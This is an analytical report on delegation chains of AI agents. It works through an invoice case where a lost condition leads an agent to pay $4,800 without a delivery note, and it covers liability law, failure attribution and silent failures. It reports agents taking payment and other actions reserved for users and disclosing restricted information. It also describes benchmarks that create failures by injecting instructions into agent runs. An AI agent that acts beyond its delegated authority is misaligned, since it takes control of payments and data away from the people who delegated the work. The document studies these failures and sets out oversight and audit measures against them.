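Suppose the delivery-note condition had reached the reconciliation agent. There is no delivery note, but the supplier's agent sends the carrier's record of the delivery, signed at the company's own loading dock. The manager presumably wanted to avoid paying for parts that never arrived, and the record is good evidence that they did arrive. Paying would therefore break the manager's instruction but serve its likely purpose.

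A capable human assistant might do the same, and an agent that can never depart from the wording of its instructions will sometimes act absurdly. For example, if the warehouse had returned the parts after the delivery note was issued, the literal instruction would still allow a payment the manager clearly would not want.

The two departures carry different risks. If the agent holds back a payment that the instruction allows, it causes a delay. If it makes a payment that the instruction forbids, it is relying on its guess about the manager's purpose, and the manager may have had another reason for the condition, such as an auditor who accepts only delivery notes. An agent two handoffs away is unlikely to know this. Xu and colleagues, like Ibrahim and Li, hold that delegation may never widen the user's authority, and by that principle the agent should not pay on the basis of the carrier's record.

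The agent should ask the manager instead. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. They argue that agents need to step outside this zone when a permissible request is ambiguous in context, by challenging the delegator or asking a person. They also want tighter control over irreversible actions. Asking about every small discrepancy would defeat the point of delegating, so an agent could reasonably use its judgement on a draft email and report what it changed, but a $4,800 payment justifies a question.

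### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to pass on the original request verbatim. This prevents omissions, but it uses more tokens and may expose confidential material to agents that don't need it. It also doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow a condition buried in a long text. In *Facts Without Rules*, GPT-5-mini disclosed restricted information in 20 of 48 cases when it had the full source with its restrictions, but in only 2 of 48 when it worked from a handoff that stated the restriction explicitly.

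A structured task contract is a form that an agent must fill in whenever it hands off a task, which makes the important parts of the task harder to overlook. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a design proposal, includes fields for the objective, deliverables, constraints, authorised actions, budget and success criteria. The form in the invoice case had no field for constraints other than the amount.

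The contents of the field affect how often agents take forbidden actions. Sun and colleagues took damaged handoffs that had led to forbidden actions in 85.2% of runs and reduced that rate to zero by adding four items: a label telling the agent to stop, the unmet condition, who could resolve it and what to do in the meantime. In a related test, the stop label alone also reduced the rate to zero, while stating the unmet condition alone left it at 73.4%. A useful entry for the invoice would therefore be "Do not pay without a delivery note. If there is none, ask the finance manager."

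Vague entries in a handoff do little to prevent disclosure. In *Facts Without Rules*, GPT-5-mini disclosed information in 35 of 48 cases when the handoff contained the instruction "use discretion" and in 2 of 48 when the handoff clearly marked the information as confidential. Adding a field that listed who could see each fact eliminated these disclosures, but when the researchers reversed the field's contents, the model disclosed information in 44 of 48 cases.

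A contract thus depends on the agent that fills it in. In *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an orchestrator copied each requirement word for word and added a rule that software could check. The software then compared the final decision with the list. With Qwen3-8B, replacing the model's lists with correct ones eliminated the remaining violations, so those violations came from errors in extracting the requirements. A set of checks that rejected suspect or incomplete lists would have refused 45.8% of ordinary requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b.

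Another approach is to check each action against the original request just before it happens. Xu and colleagues had a separate agent derive rules for every tool from the user's request. This reduced reserved actions in all six model configurations, but it also lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall and increased token use by 6.6% to 19.3%. They also tried passing the rules down the chain and letting each agent tighten them. That eliminated reserved actions, but task completion fell by up to 36.3 percentage points because supervisors removed permissions that workers needed.

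If two companies understand a phrase differently, neither a contract nor a check will resolve the difference, but their agents can restate the terms to each other before they commit. Some successful pairs in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* did this so that their records would match line by line. It takes an extra exchange, and it only works if the agents spell out what "standard" or "settle" means instead of repeating the word.

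A company can also use fewer handoffs. The single agents in *MasDrift* almost never took a reserved action, but they completed only about 85% of the tasks, compared with 97% for hierarchies. A company may accept an occasional reserved action from a hierarchy that drafts reports, because it completes more of the work, but prefer a single agent for paying suppliers, even though it leaves more tasks unfinished.

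## Who is responsible when an agent's agent causes harm

In the invoice case, $4,800 went to a supplier that may never have delivered the parts. The question "Who is responsible?" could mean any of four things.

| Sense | What it asks | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the outcome | Whose act or omission made a difference? | The assistant agent left out the condition, the form's designers gave it no field for conditions, and somebody switched the model. |
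| Being answerable | Who has to explain what happened and put it right? | The company, and within it whoever runs the payment system. |
| Being blameworthy | Who could and should have acted differently? | Perhaps whoever switched the model without comparing handoffs, or perhaps nobody. |
| Being liable | Who has to pay under the law? | The company bears the loss unless it can recover the money from someone else. |

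The party that causes harm, the party that deserves blame and the party that owes compensation can differ even when no software is involved. If a delivery driver carelessly injures a pedestrian, the driver caused the injury and deserves the blame, but the employer is usually liable too, even if it hired and trained the driver with care. An AI agent can cause harm but cannot pay compensation, and philosophers disagree about whether it could ever deserve blame.

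### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about machines that learn and so behave in ways their makers cannot predict. Applied to delegation chains, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had control over it.
2. In a long chain of agents, no person can foresee or control what the last agent does.
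3. Therefore no person is responsible for what the last agent does.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises. Tomašev and colleagues similarly worry that long delegation chains may create an "accountability vacuum", because nobody can reasonably expect a user to audit an agent several handoffs away.

If "responsible" means liable, the law contradicts premise 1. Employers pay for harm caused by careless employees, even ones they cannot watch, and in many countries manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they took every reasonable precaution. The usual justification is that whoever profits from a risky activity should bear its losses and is best placed to reduce them or insure against them.

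A defender of the argument can reply that these rules settle only who pays. A careless employee can also take the blame and learn from it, whereas an organisation that uses an agent pays even though nobody did anything wrong. It can also be unfair to hold people liable for what they can't control. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", a person whom an organisation puts in the delegation chain merely to absorb liability. A manager who had to approve 300 payments a day without time to read them would be in that position.

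This reply works for blame but not for liability. Even for blame, it is unclear that having nobody to blame is a problem. When lightning destroys a warehouse, nobody is to blame, and nobody minds that. Whether the same holds for an agent's harmful action depends on whether the action is more like lightning or more like a decision. Someone whose job application an agent has rejected can reasonably ask for a justification, which would make no sense after a lightning strike. But a company can provide one, and correct the mistake, without finding a guilty individual.

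The main objection to premise 2 is that the company deploying the agent chose the risk. Negligence law generally requires that the kind of harm was foreseeable, but not the exact sequence of events. A company that lets agents pay suppliers can foresee that they will sometimes pay wrongly, especially now that researchers such as Xu and colleagues have found hierarchies of agents taking actions that users had reserved for themselves. The company also has control before the run begins, since it decides what the payment tool checks and which payments need a person's approval.

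The reply is that no single person made these decisions. One engineer designed the handoff form, another switched the model, and a third wrote an evaluation in which every dispute has a delivery note. Each may have acted sensibly given what they knew. Other causes lie outside the company, such as the server faults that changed Claude's behaviour in 2025 without customers' knowledge. Burgess (2026) accepts in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that there may be no traceable causal link between an agent's decision and any particular human.

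His "Downstream Principle" still assigns responsibility to whoever accepts an output, because they could have refused it, and he gives the agent's owner ultimate responsibility for the agent. The principle works badly when conditions are lost. It would hold the reconciliation agent responsible first for the $4,800 payment, for accepting a handoff that gave it no reason for suspicion. Holding the owner responsible is more useful, because the owner is a company, which the law treats as a person, and the company made all three engineers' decisions. The argument may still show that no individual deserves blame for some harms, but not that nobody has to answer or pay for them.

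### Principals, agents and subagents in law

Lawyers dealt with delegation chains long before software existed. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person (the agent) agrees to act on behalf of another (the principal) and under the principal's control. The agent owes the principal loyalty and care, and can bind the principal to a contract by acting within the authority the principal has given. An agent with only apparent authority can also bind the principal, if the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission.

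A subagent is a person whom an agent appoints to do something the agent had agreed to do for the principal. Suppose a manufacturer hires a collection agency, which hires a local firm to recover a debt in another state. The agency needs the manufacturer's permission, express or implied, to hire the firm. If the firm recovers the debt and keeps the money, the agency is responsible to the manufacturer, which it would not be if the manufacturer had hired the firm directly.

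This rule would largely close the gap if AI agents were legal agents, but they are not. Both sides of an agency relationship must be persons, meaning individuals or organisations, because both have to consent and the agent has to be capable of owing duties. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as "instrumentalities" of the people who use them. A malfunction has the same legal consequences as the malfunction of any other tool, even if neither the designer nor the user anticipated it. In law, then, the company in the invoice case paid a supplier using two pieces of software, and it has no subagent to hold responsible.

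The legal position can change when an outside vendor supplies the software. A vendor is a legal person and can therefore be an agent, so a court may have to decide whether the vendor agreed to act for its customer or only provided a tool.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The law is fairly simple when one company uses one chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already flown. It also linked to a page with the real policy, which excluded completed trips. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the discount.

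In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care and negligently made a false or misleading statement, and that he reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was more accurate than another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

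Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". News reports often attribute the tribunal's words to the airline.

The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. Air Canada also never produced the contract terms it relied on, and a company that did might have had a defence. But the tribunal's reasoning does not depend on how many programs produced the answer, so the airline would presumably still have had to pay if the chatbot had received the wrong policy from a sub-agent.

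### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that other companies use to process job applications. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer rejected him, in one case less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (July 2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the federal claims to continue on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of employers. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. The court held that a vendor can fall within this definition if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants. It did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not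 sufficiently alleged that Workday finds workers for employers.

The judge, Rita Lin, had asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers who use it. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination, because they would not know the tool was doing this. If the statutes did not cover the vendor either, apparently nobody would be liable. This would be a responsibility gap in the law, but with a different cause from the one in the philosophical argument. The vendor has full foresight and control, and the gap would arise only if the legal duty applied solely to its customers.

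The court also saw no legal difference between delegating a function to an "automated agent" and delegating it to a human one. Workday is the party facing liability, so the phrase "automated agent" does not make software a legal agent.

The court was deciding a motion to dismiss, which requires it to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so it did not find that Workday discriminated or even that it acted as an agent. In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In March 2026, Lin ruled that job applicants can bring age claims based on disparate impact, meaning a practice's unequal effects regardless of intent (HR Dive, 2026). She later refused to dismiss claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims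 Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to reject proposed classes that could include millions of applicants. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions. Workday also says that each customer configures the software differently, so a court would have to decide job by job whether it was an agent, and that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the group. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. If the court accepts the configuration argument, vendors may remain liable in principle while few applicants can afford to prove it individually.

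### California's AB 316

A California statute rules out the position that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor signed the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code.

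The act has a narrower effect than its wording might suggest. Defendants can no longer use blaming the agent itself as a defence, but plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their case. Defendants can also still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can present evidence that someone else was at fault. When a chain of agents crosses companies, a defendant can therefore argue that another company's agent caused most of the harm.

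*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, found no example of a defendant succeeding with the prohibited argument. The act therefore blocks a possible defence without overturning any known result. Connecticut has a narrower rule, which since October 2026 has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

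### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, even without proof of fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May.

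Many countries were late in putting the directive into national law. In September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. They found no public progress in five others, including Spain. Where a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company and has to use the existing national rules.

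For products it covers, the directive deals well with chains of suppliers. Suppose the maker of a home heating system builds in another firm's AI agent to set the temperature, and a defect in that agent lets the pipes freeze and burst. The system's maker is liable even though the defect was in a component. The other firm is liable too, and the homeowner can claim the full amount from either. Neither can use a contract to limit its liability to the homeowner. Whichever firm pays can then try to recover money from the other under national law.

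The homeowner normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect or the causal link once the homeowner shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. Lanphear and colleagues note that the Finnish and Swedish drafts omit the word "excessively", which may make the presumption easier to obtain there.

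Under the directive, a manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. That defence fails if the defect comes from a software update within the manufacturer's control, so a manufacturer could be liable for drift if such an update made a safe agent dangerous.

Most enterprise failures fall outside the directive. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, or loss of data not used for professional purposes. The company in the invoice case is not a natural person, and a mistaken payment is not one of these harms.

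### Taking on liability or asking again

Contracts could cover some of what these laws leave out. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the parties agree in advance on "liability firebreaks" in the delegation chain. An agent that reaches one must either take on full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal to renew its authority.

The first option resembles the rule that makes a legal agent responsible for its subagents, and it would let the user claim against one party without finding out which later agent failed. The second option returns the decision to someone who knows what the original request was for. The researchers also want a permanent record of who delegated what to whom. They note that people who receive too many approval requests start approving them out of habit, so a firebreak at every handoff would probably achieve little.

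The proposal is conceptual, and the paper does not test it. The biggest difficulty with the proposal is that an agent owns nothing, so "the agent takes on liability" can only mean that some person or company has promised in advance to pay.

In the paper's model, liability follows the contracts. If A hires B, B hires C, and C's work causes a loss, then A claims from B, and B tries to recover from C. This works only if each agent has a solvent company behind it that finds it worthwhile to accept liability. Suppose one in every 1,000 payments of $4,800 is lost. The expected loss is $4.80 per payment, so a provider that charges 50 cents per payment could not afford to accept full liability.

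Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that the party doing the work should post a bond before it starts. The system would treat the task as successful unless the delegator challenged it within a fixed period by posting a matching bond. If the delegator did so, a panel of people or AI agents could settle the dispute. This suits failures that somebody notices. In the invoice case, the manager had a message confirming the settlement and no reason to challenge it, so the bond would have gone back to its owner. An error found after the deadline would lower the agent's reputation score but would not release any money.

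Insurance could cover losses that are discovered late, and the paper gives insurers a role in compensating people for losses that its other mechanisms miss. But to set premiums, insurers need to know how often agents fail in ordinary work, and most published failure rates come from tests that researchers designed to provoke failures.

Making agents legal persons would not solve the problem, because an agent with no assets still could not pay damages. The California committee's analysis quotes a law article by Michael Duffy, who warns that legal personality for AI could let the companies that profit from it avoid liability.

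### The invoice case across two companies

The supplier had no duty to enforce a condition it did not know about. Its agent was dealing with software that had a valid token and the power to pay, so a court would probably treat the settlement as an act of the company that deployed the software. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. That company is therefore unlikely to recover the $4,800 merely by showing that its agents lost the manager's condition.

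If the parts did arrive, the company owed the supplier money and has paid $800 less than the invoice. If they did not, it has paid for parts it did not receive, and its best argument is that the supplier's agent reported that they had arrived. The supplier is responsible for that statement under the reasoning in *Moffatt*. In California, AB 316 would stop the supplier from arguing that its agent made the statement autonomously.

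The company could still lose. It would have to show that it reasonably relied on the statement, even though it had disputed the invoice because its warehouse had no record of the parts. The supplier could also argue that the company's own agent was at fault for paying without checking. And courts are generally reluctant to reopen settlements, because settlements are meant to end disputes over facts that neither side has proved. The delivery-note condition would have protected the company from all these difficulties.

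A firebreak just before the payment would help only if the reconciliation agent stopped and asked for renewed authority. The company owns both agents, so if one of them "took on liability", the company would be promising to compensate itself. If an outside vendor ran the reconciliation agent, the same promise would be worth up to $4,800. The request would also have to repeat the manager's original instruction, because a message that said only "Pay $4,800, within your limit?" could easily get a yes.

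A firebreak in the company's own chain would not bind the supplier. To bind it, the two companies would need a term in their contract, such as a promise that the supplier will refund any settlement if it cannot produce a delivery note within 30 days.

Within the company, the people who let a payment depend on one line of free text, and who changed the model that wrote the line without checking its handoffs, are more responsible than the manager. The manager is easy to blame because their name is on the instruction and in the token, but they stated the condition clearly and received a report that the task was complete.

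## Tracing a bad outcome back through the chain

Before the company can decide who should answer for the $4,800 payment, somebody has to find out which agent caused it and at which step. This is called failure attribution, and it depends first on what the company recorded.

### What the record has to contain

An investigator would probably start with the payment tool's log.

| Question | Answer in the invoice case | What the payment log contains |
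|---|---|---|
| Who asked whom? | The manager asked the assistant agent, which asked the reconciliation agent. | The reconciliation agent's name |
| Under what authority? | The manager's approval to settle this invoice for up to $5,000 if a delivery note existed | A valid token |
| With what context? | The handoff form and the supplier's agent's messages | Nothing |
| Which tool ran, with what inputs? | The payment tool, with the supplier, the invoice number and $4,800 | All of this |
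| Who approved the payment? | Nobody, after the manager's first instruction | Nothing |

On this evidence, the reconciliation agent appears to be at fault, although it followed the instructions it received. The blank under approval could mean either that nobody approved the payment or that the software doesn't record approvals. The agents' traces would resolve this, but the investigator has to know that the assistant agent was involved before looking at its trace.

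Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, propose two measures of how much of a delegation chain a record preserves. They consider only the actions that matter for the company's rules, such as tool calls, outside requests and handoffs. For each action i, the true chain runs from whoever acted back to the original principal, and has length dᵢ. The recovered chain starts at the same end and stops at the first gap in the record, giving it length rᵢ. For n actions:

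- Attribution Completeness = (number of actions where rᵢ = dᵢ) / n
- Attribution Chain Depth = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

In the invoice case, the handoff has a true chain of two, the assistant agent and the manager. The negotiation with the supplier's agent and the payment each have a true chain of three, which runs back from the reconciliation agent through the assistant agent to the manager.

| Record | Recovered lengths | Attribution Completeness | Attribution Chain Depth |
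|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logs, with only the agent that acted | 1, 1, 1 | 0/3 = 0% | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| The same logs, plus a payment token that lists every actor | 1, 1, 3 | 1/3 = 33% | 5/3 = 1.67 |
| Linked traces of the whole task | 2, 3, 3 | 3/3 = 100% | 8/3 = 2.67 |

If the payment token identified the manager but not the assistant agent, the recovered chain for the payment would still have a length of one, because the gap comes right after the reconciliation agent.

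A score of 100% shows only that the record identifies everyone involved. The record could still lack the text of the handoff, and then nobody could see that the condition had disappeared. Nian and colleagues measure the contents of records separately, and they prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can tell from the record whether an agent broke the rule. For example, a company that never logs whether a delivery note exists can't check the rule "no payment without a delivery note", however many other events it stores.

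### Why a complete record may not settle the cause

Even if the company had every message, it could not identify a single cause from the messages alone, because at least four changes would each have prevented the payment. The assistant agent could have copied the condition, the reconciliation agent could have asked for proof of delivery, the supplier's agent could have said that it had none, and the payment tool could have checked the warehouse records.

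Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, use a counterfactual test. A mistake is a "decisive error" if replacing it with a correct action, while leaving everything before it unchanged, would have made the task succeed. When a run has several decisive errors, they blame the earliest. In the invoice case, that is the assistant agent's handoff.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent had the job of catching a mistake and missed it, they blame that agent. No later agent in the invoice case had that job, so the assistant agent is still at fault. But suppose the company had added a reviewing agent to compare each payment with the manager's original instruction, and the reviewer had let the $4,800 through. Zhang and colleagues would still blame the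 assistant agent, whereas Chen and colleagues would blame the reviewer. Both answers are useful, since the company would want to repair both the handoff and the review. But there is no single answer to which agent caused the failure until somebody chooses a rule.

Neither rule can identify the form that had no field for conditions, or the decision to switch models, as the cause, because these are not steps in the run. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure.

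Experts also disagree when they apply the same rule. Zhang and colleagues had three people label 184 failures, which took about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Chen and colleagues' annotators had agreement scores of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step before they discussed the difficult cases, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

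### Changing one step and running it again

The company could also actually run the counterfactual test by restoring the state just before the handoff, adding the missing condition and letting the agents continue. This is stricter than the version in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, which assumes that the later steps go right. In a rerun, the agents can make new mistakes.

The main difficulty in tracing a bad outcome is that runs vary randomly. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 multi-agent systems at least 20 times each. The pairs of agents that interacted were similar across runs (an average of 0.86 out of 1), but the order of their calls was less consistent (0.65).

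Suppose the reconciliation agent asks for a delivery note in 30% of runs even when the handoff doesn't mention one. A single rerun with the condition restored would prove little, because the agent might have asked for the note anyway. But if the agent paid in 14 of 20 runs with the original handoff and in 1 of 20 with the corrected one, the omission would have raised the chance of payment by about 65 percentage points. This would be good evidence that the omission matters in handoffs of this kind, and a strong reason to think it mattered in the actual run.

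Reruns also need a safe copy of the environment, with a dummy payment tool and a simulated version of the supplier's agent. Even then, the model's provider may have changed its servers since the original run. Chen and colleagues supplied a runnable environment with each failure they studied, but access to it raised an automated investigator's accuracy at finding the right step only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

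### How well automated attribution works

Because reading traces by hand is slow, researchers have tried using language models instead. They usually report agent accuracy, the share of failures for which a method picks the right agent, and step accuracy, the share for which it picks the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that high agent accuracy is easier to achieve because one agent may act many times, and picking any of its steps counts as correct.

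Zhang and colleagues labelled 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems to create Who&When, an early benchmark. They tried showing a model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose which half contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the step where the error occurred, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

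Newer methods do more than prompt a model with the log. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which earlier steps each step relied on, then follows suspicious steps backwards and forwards through the map. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a simple classifier on the wording of each step, and *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains one on a language model's internal activations.

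| Benchmark | Failures | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Natural | Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Natural | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | Chen and colleagues, no reruns | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | Duan and colleagues | Not reported | 27.1% |
| TraceElephant (two of its three systems) | Natural | Jin and colleagues | Not reported | 35.7% and 27.0% |
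| Who&When Pro (300 runs) | Injected | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Who&When Pro | Injected | Duan and colleagues | 85.1% | 90.9% |
| Who&When Pro | Injected | Jin and colleagues | Not reported | 91.4% |

Step accuracy on Who&When has more than tripled since 2025. Much of the gain probably came from better models, because the original halving method reached 37.5% when Deng and colleagues ran it with Qwen3.8-Max.

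TraceElephant, the benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, has 220 failures with full traces, including each agent's inputs and outputs. Without the inputs and the description of the system, step accuracy fell from 30% to 17% and agent accuracy from 66% to 54%. The model that scored 30% was also given the correct answer to the task. Step accuracy was 26.1% without that answer, a condition closer to that of a company whose agent has done something nobody has checked.

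The scores on Who&When Pro are much higher, but they deserve little weight. Its developers created the failures by adding an instruction at one step that made the agent err, so they knew in advance which step was at fault. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that the added instruction leaves traces in the wording. A classifier that read each step on its own found the error in all 311 runs of one system and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another. That method would not reveal the omission in the invoice case, because the handoff looks normal until someone compares it with the manager's instruction.

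In one of those systems, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped at the injected error. Xu and Gao's models, trained on these runs, scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. Some of Duan and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. Their classifier still found 86.75% of the errors after they masked the content words. On agent frameworks missing from its training data, it scored 49.0%, about the same as always choosing the last step.

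Automated attribution is currently better at narrowing the search for the step that caused a failure than at identifying that step. On 126 natural failures from Who&When, the top three steps ranked by Duan and colleagues' method included the correct one 77.8% of the time. However, those runs averaged only about nine steps, compared with 120 for the programming failures in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026).

Different models can also classify the same failure differently. Ma and colleagues gave three judge models the same final responses, correct answers and list of failure types. In one case, a system replied that its tools could not determine the country of a member of the Gujarat Legislative Assembly. One judge classified this as an empty answer and another as a wrong fact. The judges also missed failures that were not visible in the final response. For example, they could classify a run as a success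 when the system had found the right answer but kept reviewing it until time ran out. The test covered only the type of failure, not which agent or step caused it, and used models that are now old. Still, a company that relies on one judge should at least check whether a second agrees.

### Records that others can trust and read

If a dispute reaches a supplier or a court, the company may have to show that nobody edited the log afterwards. Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection against tampering from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, the log accepts new entries, but nobody can delete or reorder old ones. Level 2 adds a hash chain. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and each entry includes the hash of the one before, so if someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one recorded in the next entry. At level 3, the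 system also signs the entries, so an outsider can verify them without trusting the company's software.

This adds little delay. Aegis, a tool by some of the same researchers, checks each tool call before it runs and writes level 3 records, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. But it records only the agent that made the call, not the full chain behind it. In the invoice case, its records would be strong proof that the reconciliation agent made the payment, but they wouldn't show the assistant agent's involvement. Signing also can't show that an entry was true or complete when the software wrote it, or that nobody changed it before it was signed.

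Linking the agents' records requires a shared format. Ma and colleagues built their tracing on OpenTelemetry, an open standard that divides a run into "spans", one for each operation. A span can include the identifier of the span that started it, so an investigator could follow the payment back to the handoff and then to the manager's request. But agent frameworks and model providers have no common standard for what to expose, and Ma and colleagues needed adapters for different frameworks. Even a well-linked trace generally records what each step did but not what it relied on. The investigator could see that the supplier's message arrived before the payment, but would have to infer that it influenced the decision.

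Fuller records create a greater privacy problem because the text that would expose a lost condition may also contain bank details or an employee's medical history. Data-protection laws such as the EU's GDPR require companies to limit the personal data they keep, and privacy controls slowed Anthropic's search for its 2025 server faults. A company could redact the text or keep only its hash, which would later show whether a copy was genuine. But nobody can recover a missing condition from a hash, so the company still has to store the handoffs, perhaps with strict access and a deletion date. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but don't resolve it.

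Some of the evidence will belong to other companies. The supplier holds its agent's trace, which might show whether the agent had any basis for saying that the parts arrived. The model's provider holds the server logs. No one has yet solved how several parties could reach a joint finding without any of them seeing the complete record.

*RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), a protocol from the company Evolutionairy AI, proposes agreeing on the evidence beforehand. The parties would sign a statement of what the agent must do and what proof will count. Each piece of evidence would be labelled with its source, and no payment could be based on evidence below the agreed standard. The paper specifies the design but does not show it working between real companies.

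## What makes a failure silent

Failure attribution starts once somebody knows that something has gone wrong. In the invoice case nobody at the company does.

A failure is silent if no signal of it reaches someone able to act on it, so whether it is silent depends on the observer. If only the supplier knows that it never shipped the parts, the company cannot act on the failure, so the failure is silent for the company.

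### Gray failure in cloud computing

Engineers who ran cloud services described a similar problem before language-model agents existed. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo et al., 2017) draws on incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In one type of incident, a customer's virtual machine (a simulated computer rented from the provider) lost its network connection. The fault-detection software still received the machine's regular "heartbeat" signal by another route, so it treated the machine as healthy, and the fault went unrepaired until a customer complained.

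A system has a gray failure when at least one of its users, which can include other programs, detects a problem while the system's own monitoring detects none. Researchers call this mismatch differential observability.

| What the user sees | What the monitoring shows | Classification | Example with the payment agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A problem | A problem | Ordinary failure, such as a crash | The payment tool is down, and the manager gets an error. |
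| No problem | A problem | A fault the system can repair early, or a false alarm | A request times out, and the harness repeats it. |
| A problem | No problem | Gray failure | The manager notices that there is no delivery note, while the dashboard shows a successful payment. |
| No problem | No problem | No failure, apart from minor latent faults | The agents pay $4,800 without a delivery note, and the manager reads a reassuring confirmation. |

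The last row shows why gray failure is too narrow a concept for agents. The $4,800 payment does not count as a failure under this classification, because neither the manager nor the monitoring detected a problem. This rule suits a cloud service, whose purpose is to work for its users. But an agent's decision can be wrong even when everyone who sees it is satisfied, so silent failure has to be defined by a standard that does not depend on what anyone noticed. Here that standard is the manager's instruction. *Gray Failure* (Huang and Li, 2024), a set of conference slides, describes a component that "appears to be working but is broken", a looser wording that fits agents better.

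Cloud faults also tend to become more obvious over time. Huang and colleagues describe a typical progression from a minor fault to a gray failure to a complete outage. For example, a program may slowly use up a computer's memory until there is a crash. A wrong payment does not crash anything, so it could stay in the accounts unnoticed for years.

*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the software that connects applications to language models, describes software that accidentally drops one of the user's messages from a conversation. The model answers from what remains, and the monitoring records a success. The catalogue's discussion is headed "Why Silent Failures Dominate", but the catalogue is deliberately small and has only two silent entries, so it is better evidence of how these failures happen than of how common they are.

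### Unread alerts, late discoveries and disputed answers

Suppose the payment tool had emailed a warning about the missing delivery note to a shared mailbox that nobody opens. The failure would still be silent, because nobody would have seen the warning. If the manager had read the warning and ignored it, the failure would not be silent, and adding another warning would probably not help.

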